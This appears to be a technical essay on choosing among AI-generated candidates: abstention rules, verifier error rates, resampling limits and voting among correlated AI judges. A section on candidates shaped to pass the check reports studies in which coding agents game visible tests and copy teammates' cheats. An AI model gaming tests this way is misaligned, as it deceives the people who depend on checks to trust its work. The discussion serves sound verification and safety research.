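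The formula comes from the hardest cases the system still answers. If κ is 0.5, α is 5% and the measurement noise has variance 1, the gap between the best two options is below 0.1 in about 5% of cases, and the system can abstain on those. In the hardest remaining case the gap is 0.1, and dividing the trials between the best two options gives an error rate of about exp(−0.1² × *T*/8), which matches the formula. At 10,000 trials that is roughly four in a million, compared with at least 0.4% for a system that always answers. About 550 more trials halve the abstaining system's error rate. These are approximations for many trials and a small α, but in simulations with five options the errors also fell much faster once the system could abstain.

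In the follow-up *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, Huang, Hou and Tan (2026) fixed the permitted error rate instead and asked how many trials are needed to meet it. Their method screens the options in rounds of increasing size, then tests the leading option on fresh trials and usually abstains if that option doesn't stay ahead. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many trials without abstention, but about one and a half times as many with a fixed share of abstentions.

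The exponential gain appears only on average over many problems, some of which are near-ties. For one problem with a fixed gap, errors already fall exponentially without abstention, so the option to abstain adds little. A more serious limit for choosing patches is that the method abstains when the best option is hard to identify, regardless of whether any option is good. It recommends a useless patch if that patch is clearly better than the others, and it abstains when two excellent patches are nearly tied, although either would do. The result suits a drug trial that must establish which of two compounds is better. Someone who needs only a good patch should compare each one with the requirements and the acceptance threshold, and choose at random between good ones that tie.

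### Abandoning an attempt midway

A system can eliminate a candidate before it finishes writing it. In the method of Davidov and colleagues, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores some number *r* in between. As the system writes an answer, it keeps estimating the answer's value, which is the probability that it will be correct, and stops as soon as the value falls below *r*. On this scale, *r* is the acceptance threshold from the patch example, which was 0.9 when abstaining carried no penalty.

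To estimate the value, Davidov and colleagues let a model write many complete answers and marked each one right or wrong. They then trained a small network to predict the mark from the model's internal state after each token, a short piece of text. They compared this method with others that decide whether to abstain before the first token or at one fixed later point. The results below are for competition problems, with each method abstaining 90% of the time.

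| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Best other method | Stopping at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 43% | 75% | 91% |

On grade-school problems, where both models were already right almost 90% of the time, abstaining on a tenth of the questions raised accuracy to 92%. The method saves less computing than deciding before writing begins, because the model has to write part of an answer first. At 10% abstention, it saved 63% to 86% as much. Both models are small, and it is not yet known whether the gains carry over to much larger ones.

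Under Davidov and colleagues' rule, a higher *r* makes the system abstain more often, and accuracy rose with abstention in their tests. This implies that a higher *r* makes the released answers more accurate, although they write that a lower *r* does.

If the value estimates are exact, the rule does at least as well as deciding at the start or never abstaining. It can do worse than a single check at a later point, because the model sometimes corrects its mistake in an attempt that looks bad, so waiting for even a few more lines of text has option value.

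The rule also assumes that the system will release whatever it finishes. If a reliable test will check the finished patch, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, so the system should continue even when the chance of success is much lower. Suppose a half-written patch has a 20% chance of success, a correct patch is worth 1, and finishing the attempt uses computing time worth 0.05. Continuing is worth 0.15 on average, even though nobody should merge a patch that is only 20% likely to be correct. If a fresh attempt would do better with the same computing time, the system should start again.

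### When nothing survives

An empty pool is a legitimate result, and the agent should abstain by default, but the filters may have removed a correct candidate. Suppose that half of all pools hold exactly one correct patch and the rest hold none, and that five filters reject every wrong patch but each independently reject 5% of correct ones. About 18% of the pools that end up empty did contain a correct patch. The team can therefore look at which filter removed each patch. If one filter rejected nearly everything, or was the only one that several patches failed, the team can repeat that check with a slower, more reliable method without relaxing the requirement.

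The system can also generate more candidates, giving the generator the reasons the earlier ones failed. A repaired patch is a new candidate and has to pass every filter from the start, because a change that fixes one failure can cause another. Similarly, Co-Scientist's agents never overwrite a hypothesis when they improve it, and the improved version has to compete in the tournament like any other.

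Relaxing a requirement after the search is riskier, because everyone can see which candidate would benefit. Suppose that a team has ruled out any patch that changes how other programs call its software, and the best patch makes such a change. The team has a good reason to relax the rule if it learns that no other program uses the function in question, because that fact would have justified a narrower rule from the start. Having no other patch is not a good reason, since it would not have justified dropping the rule before the search. The team should write down its reason and apply the new rule to the whole pool, including patches that the old rule removed before later filters were applied.

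A deadline makes abstaining more harmful, so the formula for the acceptance threshold can justify accepting a patch that is less likely to be correct. But a patch that breaks other programs is still unusable. Requirements can change more freely in exploratory research. Co-Scientist, for example, lets scientists revise their goal after reading its hypotheses. A revised goal is in effect a new task, and if a hypothesis inspired the revision, satisfying the new goal doesn't count as passing a test.

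## Checking what remains with an imperfect verifier

A candidate that meets every written requirement can still be wrong, so the system needs a verifier, and a verifier also makes mistakes. What a pass is worth depends on three numbers. One is the base rate, *π*. The second is the share of correct candidates that pass, *T*, known as the true positive rate. The third is the share of wrong candidates that pass, *F*, known as the false positive rate. Bayes' rule combines them:

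P(correct, given a pass) = *Tπ* / (*Tπ* + *F*(1 − *π*)).

The numerator is the share of all candidates that are correct and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass. In the patch example, *π* is 5%, *T* is 90% and *F* is 5%, so the result is 0.045/0.0925, or about 49%. This matches the result from counting the patches and is well below the 90% threshold for merging.

Here wrong patches outnumber correct ones 19 to 1, so even if a test catches 95% of the wrong ones, about as many wrong patches as correct ones will pass. A patch that passes is only about 50% likely to be correct. It would be about 95% likely if half the patches had been correct to begin with.

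### Adding a second check

Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the test suite and errs independently of it. On average, 8.1 of the 9 correct patches that passed the test suite also pass the second check, but only 0.475 of the 9.5 wrong ones do. A patch that passes both checks is 94% likely to be correct, which is above the bar.

Independence does most of the work in this calculation. A wrong patch that fooled the first check may be unusually deceptive, or both checks may overlook the same kind of input. What matters is how often the second check passes the wrong patches that have already passed the first:

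| Share of the remaining wrong patches that also pass the second check | Chance that a patch passing both is correct |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 94% |
| 10% | 90% (just under the bar) |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 63% |

If the second check repeats the first and gives the same verdicts, the figure stays at 49% however often the team runs it. As with filters, the team has to measure the second check's error rate on the patches that reach it.

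Different AI models can make many of the same mistakes when checking answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on one model's answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. One judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine calls, each to a randomly picked judge, raised these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%, so a pass became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Iyengar proves that taking the majority of repeated checks lowers the precision a system can reach if it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. On graduate-level science questions, the same judges shared fewer mistakes. Nine calls cut wrong acceptances by a quarter, and with 64 candidates per question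 the system submitted a correct answer 4.8 percentage points more often.

### What a further check is worth

A further check is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Without the second check, the team merges nothing, so it gains nothing. The check gives each patch that passed the test suite a 43.8% chance of becoming a correct merge and a 2.6% chance of becoming a wrong one. If a correct merge is worth 1 and a wrong one −9, the check is worth 0.438 − 9 × 0.026, or about 0.2 per patch. The team should therefore run it if it costs less than about a fifth of the value of a correct merge.

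The team needs only one patch, so it can check the survivors one at a time and merge the first that passes. This takes 2.2 checks on average and produces a merge worth 0.45, again about 0.2 per check.

The same check is worthless when its result wouldn't change what the team does. If a patch is already 99% likely to be correct, failing the check lowers that only to 91%, so the team would merge it either way. If 20% of the remaining wrong patches pass the check, even a pass leaves the probability at 81%, so the team would merge nothing based on this check alone.

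But checks that achieve nothing alone may be valuable together. For example, passing the original test suite never justifies a merge by itself. Without that suite, though, passing the second check would also raise the probability to at most 49%, from a base rate of 5%. So it makes sense to value a planned series of checks as a whole, and to stop partway once the remaining checks can no longer change the outcome.

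### Why more attempts do not make up for a weak check

When nothing passes, a system can write more candidates until something does. This is called resampling, and with a perfect verifier it would eventually solve any problem the generator has some chance of solving. With an imperfect one, the chance of submitting a correct candidate after *N* attempts is

precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ),

where *s* is the chance that any one attempt passes and the system picks at random among those that do. For the patches this is 42% after 20 attempts and 49% after 200, and it is still 49% after a million, because more attempts leave the precision unchanged.

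Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with a few tests per problem. They used these tests as the verifier, and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests, to decide which solutions were really correct. They collected at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

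The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. For several models the share was so large that unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. The wrong solutions that passed were also worse in other ways, such as ignoring instructions about naming and comments.

The team then gave each correct submission a value of 1, subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for each wrong one, and ignored the cost of computing. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. Across the experiments, it was often below 10, though for some models it was much higher when the penalty was small. When the penalty was large enough, the best number was zero.

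A simple model in the paper puts numbers on the reason, which is that the tasks left after a few attempts are mostly hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 58% of tasks were easy and it solved those 87% of the time, against 13% for the hard ones. The tests passed every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. For a task on which every earlier attempt failed the tests, those figures give:

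| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance that a solution passing on this attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

The acceptance threshold determines when to stop. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50% and the system should make two attempts. If a wrong solution does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80% and the system should try once. At nine times the harm, the threshold is 90%, which even the first attempt doesn't reach, so the system should abstain without trying.

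These models are old, and current ones solve far harder problems, so the best numbers of attempts in the paper are no guide for current systems. The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any generator whose wrong answers sometimes pass. In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed the same solutions and added 80,403 programs written for programming contests, checked first against the public tests and then against the full set. That work also uses older models, but it confirms the main pattern and reveals a complication.

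Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which is one minus precision. Iyengar uses it as defined above, for the share of wrong solutions that pass, and that share rises as models improve. On HumanEval it was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, even though its mistakes are harder to catch. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and correct solutions always passed, a passing solution would have an 88% chance of being correct if it came from the weak model and 97% if it came from the strong one.

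*F* depends on both the verifier and the generator, so a team that upgrades the model writing its patches can't rely on the error rates it measured for the old one. A test suite has no cut-off to adjust, but for a verifier that gives scores, moving the cut-off may be enough. Iyengar found that, with a fixed cut-off, a larger model's wrong answers passed more often than a smaller model's under 16 of 19 scoring models. When each generator had its own cut-off, this happened under only 9 of 19.

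### Strict and lenient settings

Many verifiers produce a score and accept everything above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off lets fewer wrong candidates through but also rejects more correct ones. A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, shows this trade-off by plotting *T* against *F* for every possible cut-off. Suppose an AI judge scores the 5%-correct patches, and the team considers three cut-offs:

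| Cut-off | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Precision | Patches needed per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 20% | 21% | 4 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 49% | 11 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.3% | 91% | 30 |

Only the strict cut-off meets the requirement, and it rejects 40% of the correct patches. That hardly matters when the pool contains ten correct patches, because the judge will almost certainly pass at least one, but if there is only one, it has a 40% chance of being rejected.

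The best cut-off therefore depends on how many attempts the system can make. Iyengar tested this on an agent that repairs real software bugs, with a model scoring each patch. When the agent made only one attempt, requiring a score of 0.5 cut the share of bugs it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent had no others to submit. The paper's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. Counting only fixed bugs treats an abstention and a wrong patch as equally bad, but a team that loses 9 from a bad merge would not submit unfiltered patches that are right a third of the time.

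*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a given question, the accuracy of resampling depends only on the base rate and the ROC curve. Precision at any cut-off depends on the ratio *T*/*F*, which is the slope of the line from the plot's bottom-left corner to the cut-off's point on the curve. As the cut-off rises, accuracy approaches a limit set by the curve's slope at that corner. The patches need a ratio of at least 171. If the curve starts with a slope of 50 and only gets flatter, no cut-off can make a passing patch more than about 72% likely to be correct. But if some correct patches score higher than every wrong one, a high enough cut-off rejects every wrong patch and still passes some correct ones.

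A small trial may not reveal which case applies. Lenient filtering depends on the top-right end of the curve and strict filtering on the bottom-left, and it is hard to predict one end from the other. Dorner and colleagues show a grade-school mathematics question on which different verifiers did equally well when the system drew few answers, but very differently as it drew more. For the same reason, a summary of the whole curve can mislead. For example, *UniScale* (2026), which tests methods for dividing computing effort among models, reports an area under the curve of 0.81 over 105,840 answers. A random correct answer therefore outscores a random wrong one 81% of the time, but we can infer little from this about the very highest scores.

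So a team has to measure a verifier at the cut-off it plans to use. A strict cut-off requires testing many wrong candidates. If 0.3% of wrong candidates pass, only about three in a sample of 1,000 will pass, which is too few to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.6%.

### How different verifiers fail

Proof checkers come closest to having no false positives. If one accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, although someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. A checker can reject a sound argument or run out of time on it, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that this is less serious than a false positive, because the system can keep writing proofs until one passes. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem is much less reliable. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found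 that such checks pass solutions with flawed reasoning, and that generating more solutions does not fix this.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and accept any program that behaves properly on those inputs. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), some developer-written tests never run the code that a patch changed, and others run it without checking what matters about the result. Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an audit of three repair systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong on average. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which used contest problems whose tests are designed to catch wrong programs, experts rejected only 4 of 216 passing patches.

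Those tests were mostly written by people, and Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a model writes them. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had current coding agents write tests for 619 reported bugs, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches already known to be correct or wrong. The last column below shows the result of using each set of tests as the second check in the patch example. The calculation assumes that the set's errors are independent of the first suite's and that every wrong patch the set doesn't reject passes.

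| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Chance that a patch passing both checks is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50% | 89% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 86% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 74% | 74% |

None of them would justify a merge. The benchmark leaves out bugs that every test writer found easy, so results on ordinary bugs may be better. GPT-5.6-sol's tests also rejected half of the correct patches, a problem that the HumanEval experiments could not show because they used human-written tests that every correct solution passes. In one case, the bug was that a web server would not start when its configuration listed several addresses. The model's tests did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, and so accepted a wrong patch. They also required an error message for an empty setting, and so rejected a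 correct patch. The bug report mentioned neither point, so whether the tests were wrong depends partly on what "correct" means.

AI judges can assess work that no test covers, but their reliability depends on how well they know the subject. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defended an answer as a list of specific claims while a smaller model challenged the weakest of them. The system counted an answer as reliable only if the smaller model accepted it and the first model never changed it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging, 77% of answers qualified and 84% of those were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. With GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, 43% qualified and 98% of those were correct. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, however, the answers that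 some weak pairs accepted were no more accurate than the ones they rejected, and in some cases were less accurate.

Judges can also be improved. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports better selection when a model scores on a finer scale, evaluates each candidate several times and grades each criterion separately. Repetition alone doesn't always help, as the results for the mathematics judges above show.

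A scientific hypothesis usually gets its second check from replication. An experiment that detects a real effect 90% of the time, and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none, has the same error rates as the test suite. If 5% of the hypotheses are true, a hypothesis with one positive result has a 49% chance of being true, and a second positive result from an independent replication raises that to 94%. Fresh data make the random errors independent, but a replication that uses the same faulty instrument or the same biased sample will repeat the mistake.

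### Candidates shaped to pass the check

So far, *F* has described mistakes that pass by accident. A coding agent that can see the tests may also engage in reward hacking, writing code only to pass them, for example by returning the expected answer to one particular test. Such a candidate passes nearly every time, whatever the measured false positive rate.

A few patches that exploit flaws in the test suite are enough to make the calculation wrong. Suppose that 10% of the wrong patches in the example do this and always pass. Then 27.6 wrong patches pass instead of 9.5, and a passing patch is only 25% likely to be correct. Even if the second check catches these patches as often as it catches ordinary mistakes, a patch that passes both checks is 85% likely to be correct, which is below the required threshold.

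*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how often agents cheat and whether they learn to cheat from each other. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test and a pass was evidence against a candidate. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. The honest options were therefore to submit a correct program that failed the test or to abstain.

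Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while 4 of 68 team members cheated when it was removed.

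When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measure of a verifier, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but since many also copied rejected cheats, they probably learned the method from the record too.

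One planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved to a second problem. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

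Models differ greatly in how they respond to cheats they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from other agents' code while GPT-5.5 almost never did, so a model's record in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. How often cheating starts by itself in working systems is still unknown.

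Bayes' rule becomes harder to apply because *F* now changes while the system runs. A team might measure *F* at 5% when agents work separately, then find it much higher once the agents are connected and the first cheat has been accepted. The candidates are also no longer independent, because twenty passing patches may all derive from one. Removing duplicates may not reveal this, since every agent that cheated wrote its own code in the experiment where Vaid checked this.

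Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, because agents can't tailor their code to tests they can't see. Warnings should also come before a cheat is marked as accepted. When an honest agent had warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the shared record. Hu and colleagues found that using separate agents to review code let fewer cheats through but also rejected some genuine solutions. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record stops the spread. Until someone does, it is safer to have agents write their candidates without seeing each other's submissions or verdicts, although this also prevents them from building on each other's good work.

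## Counting agreement among candidates

When agents write their candidates separately, agreement among the candidates is also evidence. If twelve of twenty attempts at a sum give 641 and no other answer appears more than twice, 641 is probably right, even though nobody has checked any of the attempts.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) applied this idea to language models. A model works through the same question up to 40 times, and the system returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result in which 40 attempts raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school mathematics.

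In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied groups, such as juries, that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that each voter is right more often than not and that voters make their errors independently. Under assumptions like these, *Jury theorems* explains, larger groups are more reliable and very large ones are almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

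When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will usually win. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick that answer, while a single attempt would still be right 30% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, a vote over 64 attempts did worse than one attempt on most hard science problems. The level of agreement in a few attempts did not reveal which problems these were.

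Counting agreement has the same weakness with the 200 patches from the earlier example. Ten of them are correct and behave alike, so if eleven others share a mistake, a wrong patch will have the most agreement.

### Vote share as a reason to abstain

A system can use agreement to pick an answer or, by requiring a minimum share of the votes, to decide whether to answer at all. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared the two uses by running agents three times on each question. Returning the majority answer improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved accuracy by 6 to 14 points, to 87% or 88%, for three of the four models, but those models then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Checking for agreement also failed to catch many errors, since in 61% of the cases where Claude was wrong, it was wrong consistently.

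A share measured on a few attempts is also noisy. If a model gives some answer half the time, that answer will get at least 8 votes out of 10 about 5% of the time. More attempts reduce this noise. *BARS* (2026) describes a method that draws answers one by one within a budget and can abstain from naming a majority. But more attempts can only establish which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is right.

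This matters more for models that reason before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. A minimum share that works for a model with reasoning off may therefore be too low with it on. No method of weighting the votes reliably beat a plain majority across 280 combinations of method, model and question set. One common weight, the probability the model assigns to its own answer, favoured correct answers with reasoning off but wrong ones with it on.

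### Voting on every step of a long task

Voting works best on small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg as a spare, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would, on average, make its first mistake around move 100.

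MAKER prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or don't follow the required format, and counts each remaining reply as one vote. It keeps drawing replies until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, then passes that answer's position to the next step.

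If each vote is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

This is because swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer *k* ahead gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. The swapped sequence is less likely by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ. Every winning sequence has such a counterpart, so this factor gives the odds that the winner is right.

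At *p* = 99% accuracy per vote and *k* = 3, the odds are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. That leaves about one expected error in the whole task and roughly a one-in-three chance of a perfect run. With *k* = 4, the expected number of errors falls to 0.01. This adds only about one vote per step, since a step needs about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, which is 3.1 for *k* = 3 and 4.1 for *k* = 4.

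Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that made roughly one error in 1,000 short replies, and set *k* to 3. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The hardest step took 18 votes. In the wrong replies to that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Those votes split between two answers that had the same illegal move but different positions after it.

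Discarding bad replies helped mainly with steps like this one. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. Both were wrong much more often when the program repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them.

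MAKER needs small steps, because two replies that each contain hundreds of moves will rarely match. It also needs the right answer at each step to be at least as likely as any wrong one. If the model gives a wrong move 60% of the time and the right move 40% of the time, the right move wins the vote only 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and less than 2% of the time with *k* = 10. The experiment provides little evidence about planning, because every prompt contained the strategy.

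MAKER cannot abstain, and keeps drawing replies until one wins the vote. Limiting the votes per step would let it stop and ask for help at a doubtful step, before a wrong move spoils all the later ones.

### What shared errors do to a vote

Voters' errors are rarely independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that votes are independent only if no common cause comes between them and the truth. Jurors all hear the same evidence, so misleading evidence can mislead them all. Several AI judges that read the same ambiguous bug report can also all misunderstand it in the same way.

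Let *r* be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both voters always go wrong together. The average of *N* votes is then only as precise as the average of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight votes at *r* = 0.3, which count as 2.6. As *N* grows, the figure approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation even a million votes count as only 3.3.

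Li and Hai measured such correlations on 174,384 votes from the 28 models in their panels. The models approved or rejected factual claims, worked mathematics solutions, short programs and answers to trick questions. When one model voted repeatedly on the same item, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes barely reduced the losses. The median correlation between models from different families was about 0.6.

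These are latent correlations, which are not the same as *r*. Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden score that falls above or below a cut-off, and estimate the correlation between the scores. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.37.

Part of each hidden score is common to all the judges, and the rest is particular to one judge. A large panel averages out the particular parts but not the common one. If each judge is right with probability *p* and the latent correlation is *ρ*, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

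Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.6, this is about 14%. A single judge is wrong 20% of the time, so endless voting removes less than a third of the errors. Most pairs of openly available models from different families had correlations between 0.24 and 0.85, which gives floors between 4% and 18%.

Larger panels also helped only modestly in practice. Going from 3 randomly chosen models to 25 cut losses by 11% to 21% on three tasks and slightly increased them on mathematics, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing. The judges in these tests gave one-word answers. When Li and Hai let five models reason about the factual claims first, the correlation between repeated votes of one model fell from 1.00 to 0.80, so repeated votes may help somewhat more with current reasoning models.

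### Mixing different models

Using different models does not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

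Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. They asked AI judges which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes counted as only 1.4 independent votes. The errors of a panel of ten judges, five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, so its ten votes counted as 3.5.

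Despite this, the three strong models were the better panel. On the same 400 pairs of responses, their majority was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the majority of the ten (counting ties as errors). The effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel adds, but it does not predict the panel's accuracy. Combining six strong models with five small ones raised the effective number to 3.8 but gave 91.5% accuracy, slightly below the three strong models alone. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the strong models had less of an advantage, and the mixed panel was more accurate than they were (71% compared with 68%).

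Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, argues for using panels of different models. Four models from different companies each solved a problem once, independently, and the system returned the most common answer. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the panel got 70% right, while a vote over 32 attempts by one of its models got 43%. Part of that gap could come from stronger models in the panel. When Liu compared panels with equal accuracy and size, distinct models were still 12.5 to 16.7 points ahead of one repeated model, though on 30 problems that is only four or five answers. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.47) than between repeated attempts by the same model (0.68).

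A correlation of 0.47 is still high, but the type of question helps explain why the panel did well. Judges who can only approve or reject all cast the same vote when they are wrong, whereas judges who have to produce a number can be wrong in different ways. This splits the wrong votes, so the right answer can still get the most.

Liu's results on when to abstain fit this explanation. On 500 mathematics problems, all four models agreed about 85% of the time, and the shared answer was right in 99.5% of those cases. On 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, they agreed on only 26 and were wrong on 6 of those. Some of these errors came from a habit all four models shared, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. Requiring more agreement could not have caught these errors, because all four models already agreed.

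Liu also reports that a panel does not beat its best member when the members differ greatly in ability. A team that knows which model is best may do better to take that model's answer and use the others' agreement to decide whether to release it. Asking two models first, and the other two only when the first pair disagreed, matched the full panel's accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems with an average of 2.2 calls per problem.

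Giving one model several different instructions is a poor substitute. Nitarach tested this on 50 olympiad-level problems, with eight attempts at each. The model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs with identical instructions, and 38 with an even mix of four strategies. Nitarach argues that repeated attempts already make unrelated errors, but the formula behind this explanation gives −1/(*N* − 1) for any split vote, so the data do not support it. A simpler explanation is that none of the alternative strategies was better than the original and most were worse.

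### How many approvals to require

A panel can require any number of approvals to accept a candidate, not just a simple majority. Raising the requirement from five approvals to six affects only candidates with exactly five. The change is worthwhile if the harm avoided by rejecting the bad ones outweighs the benefit lost by rejecting the good ones. This is true more often when wrong acceptances do more harm. Li and Hai prove that the best requirement therefore rises or stays the same as wrong acceptances become more harmful, even if the judges' errors are correlated.

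In the patch example, nine judges each approve 75% of correct patches and 25% of wrong ones. The odds that a patch is correct start at 1 to 19. If the judges err independently, each approval multiplies those odds by three and each rejection divides them by three. The last column of the table differs only in assuming that 5% of wrong patches contain a mistake none of the judges can detect, so all nine approve them.

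| Approvals out of nine | Chance that the patch is correct, independent errors | Chance that it is correct, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 14% |
| 6 | 59% | 60% |
| 7 | 93% | 93% |
| 8 | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 7% |

If errors are independent, a simple majority is far too weak a threshold. Six approvals are enough if a bad merge does as much harm as a good merge does good, and meeting the 90% bar requires seven.

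The blind spot makes unanimity the weakest result in the table. A correct patch gets nine approvals only 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹), and a wrong patch gets them 5% of the time, but wrong patches are 19 times as common. A patch with one rejection is safer because we know the judges could see its faults, if it had any. Accepting patches with seven or more approvals would be right only 38% of the time, compared with 96% for accepting only those with exactly seven or eight.

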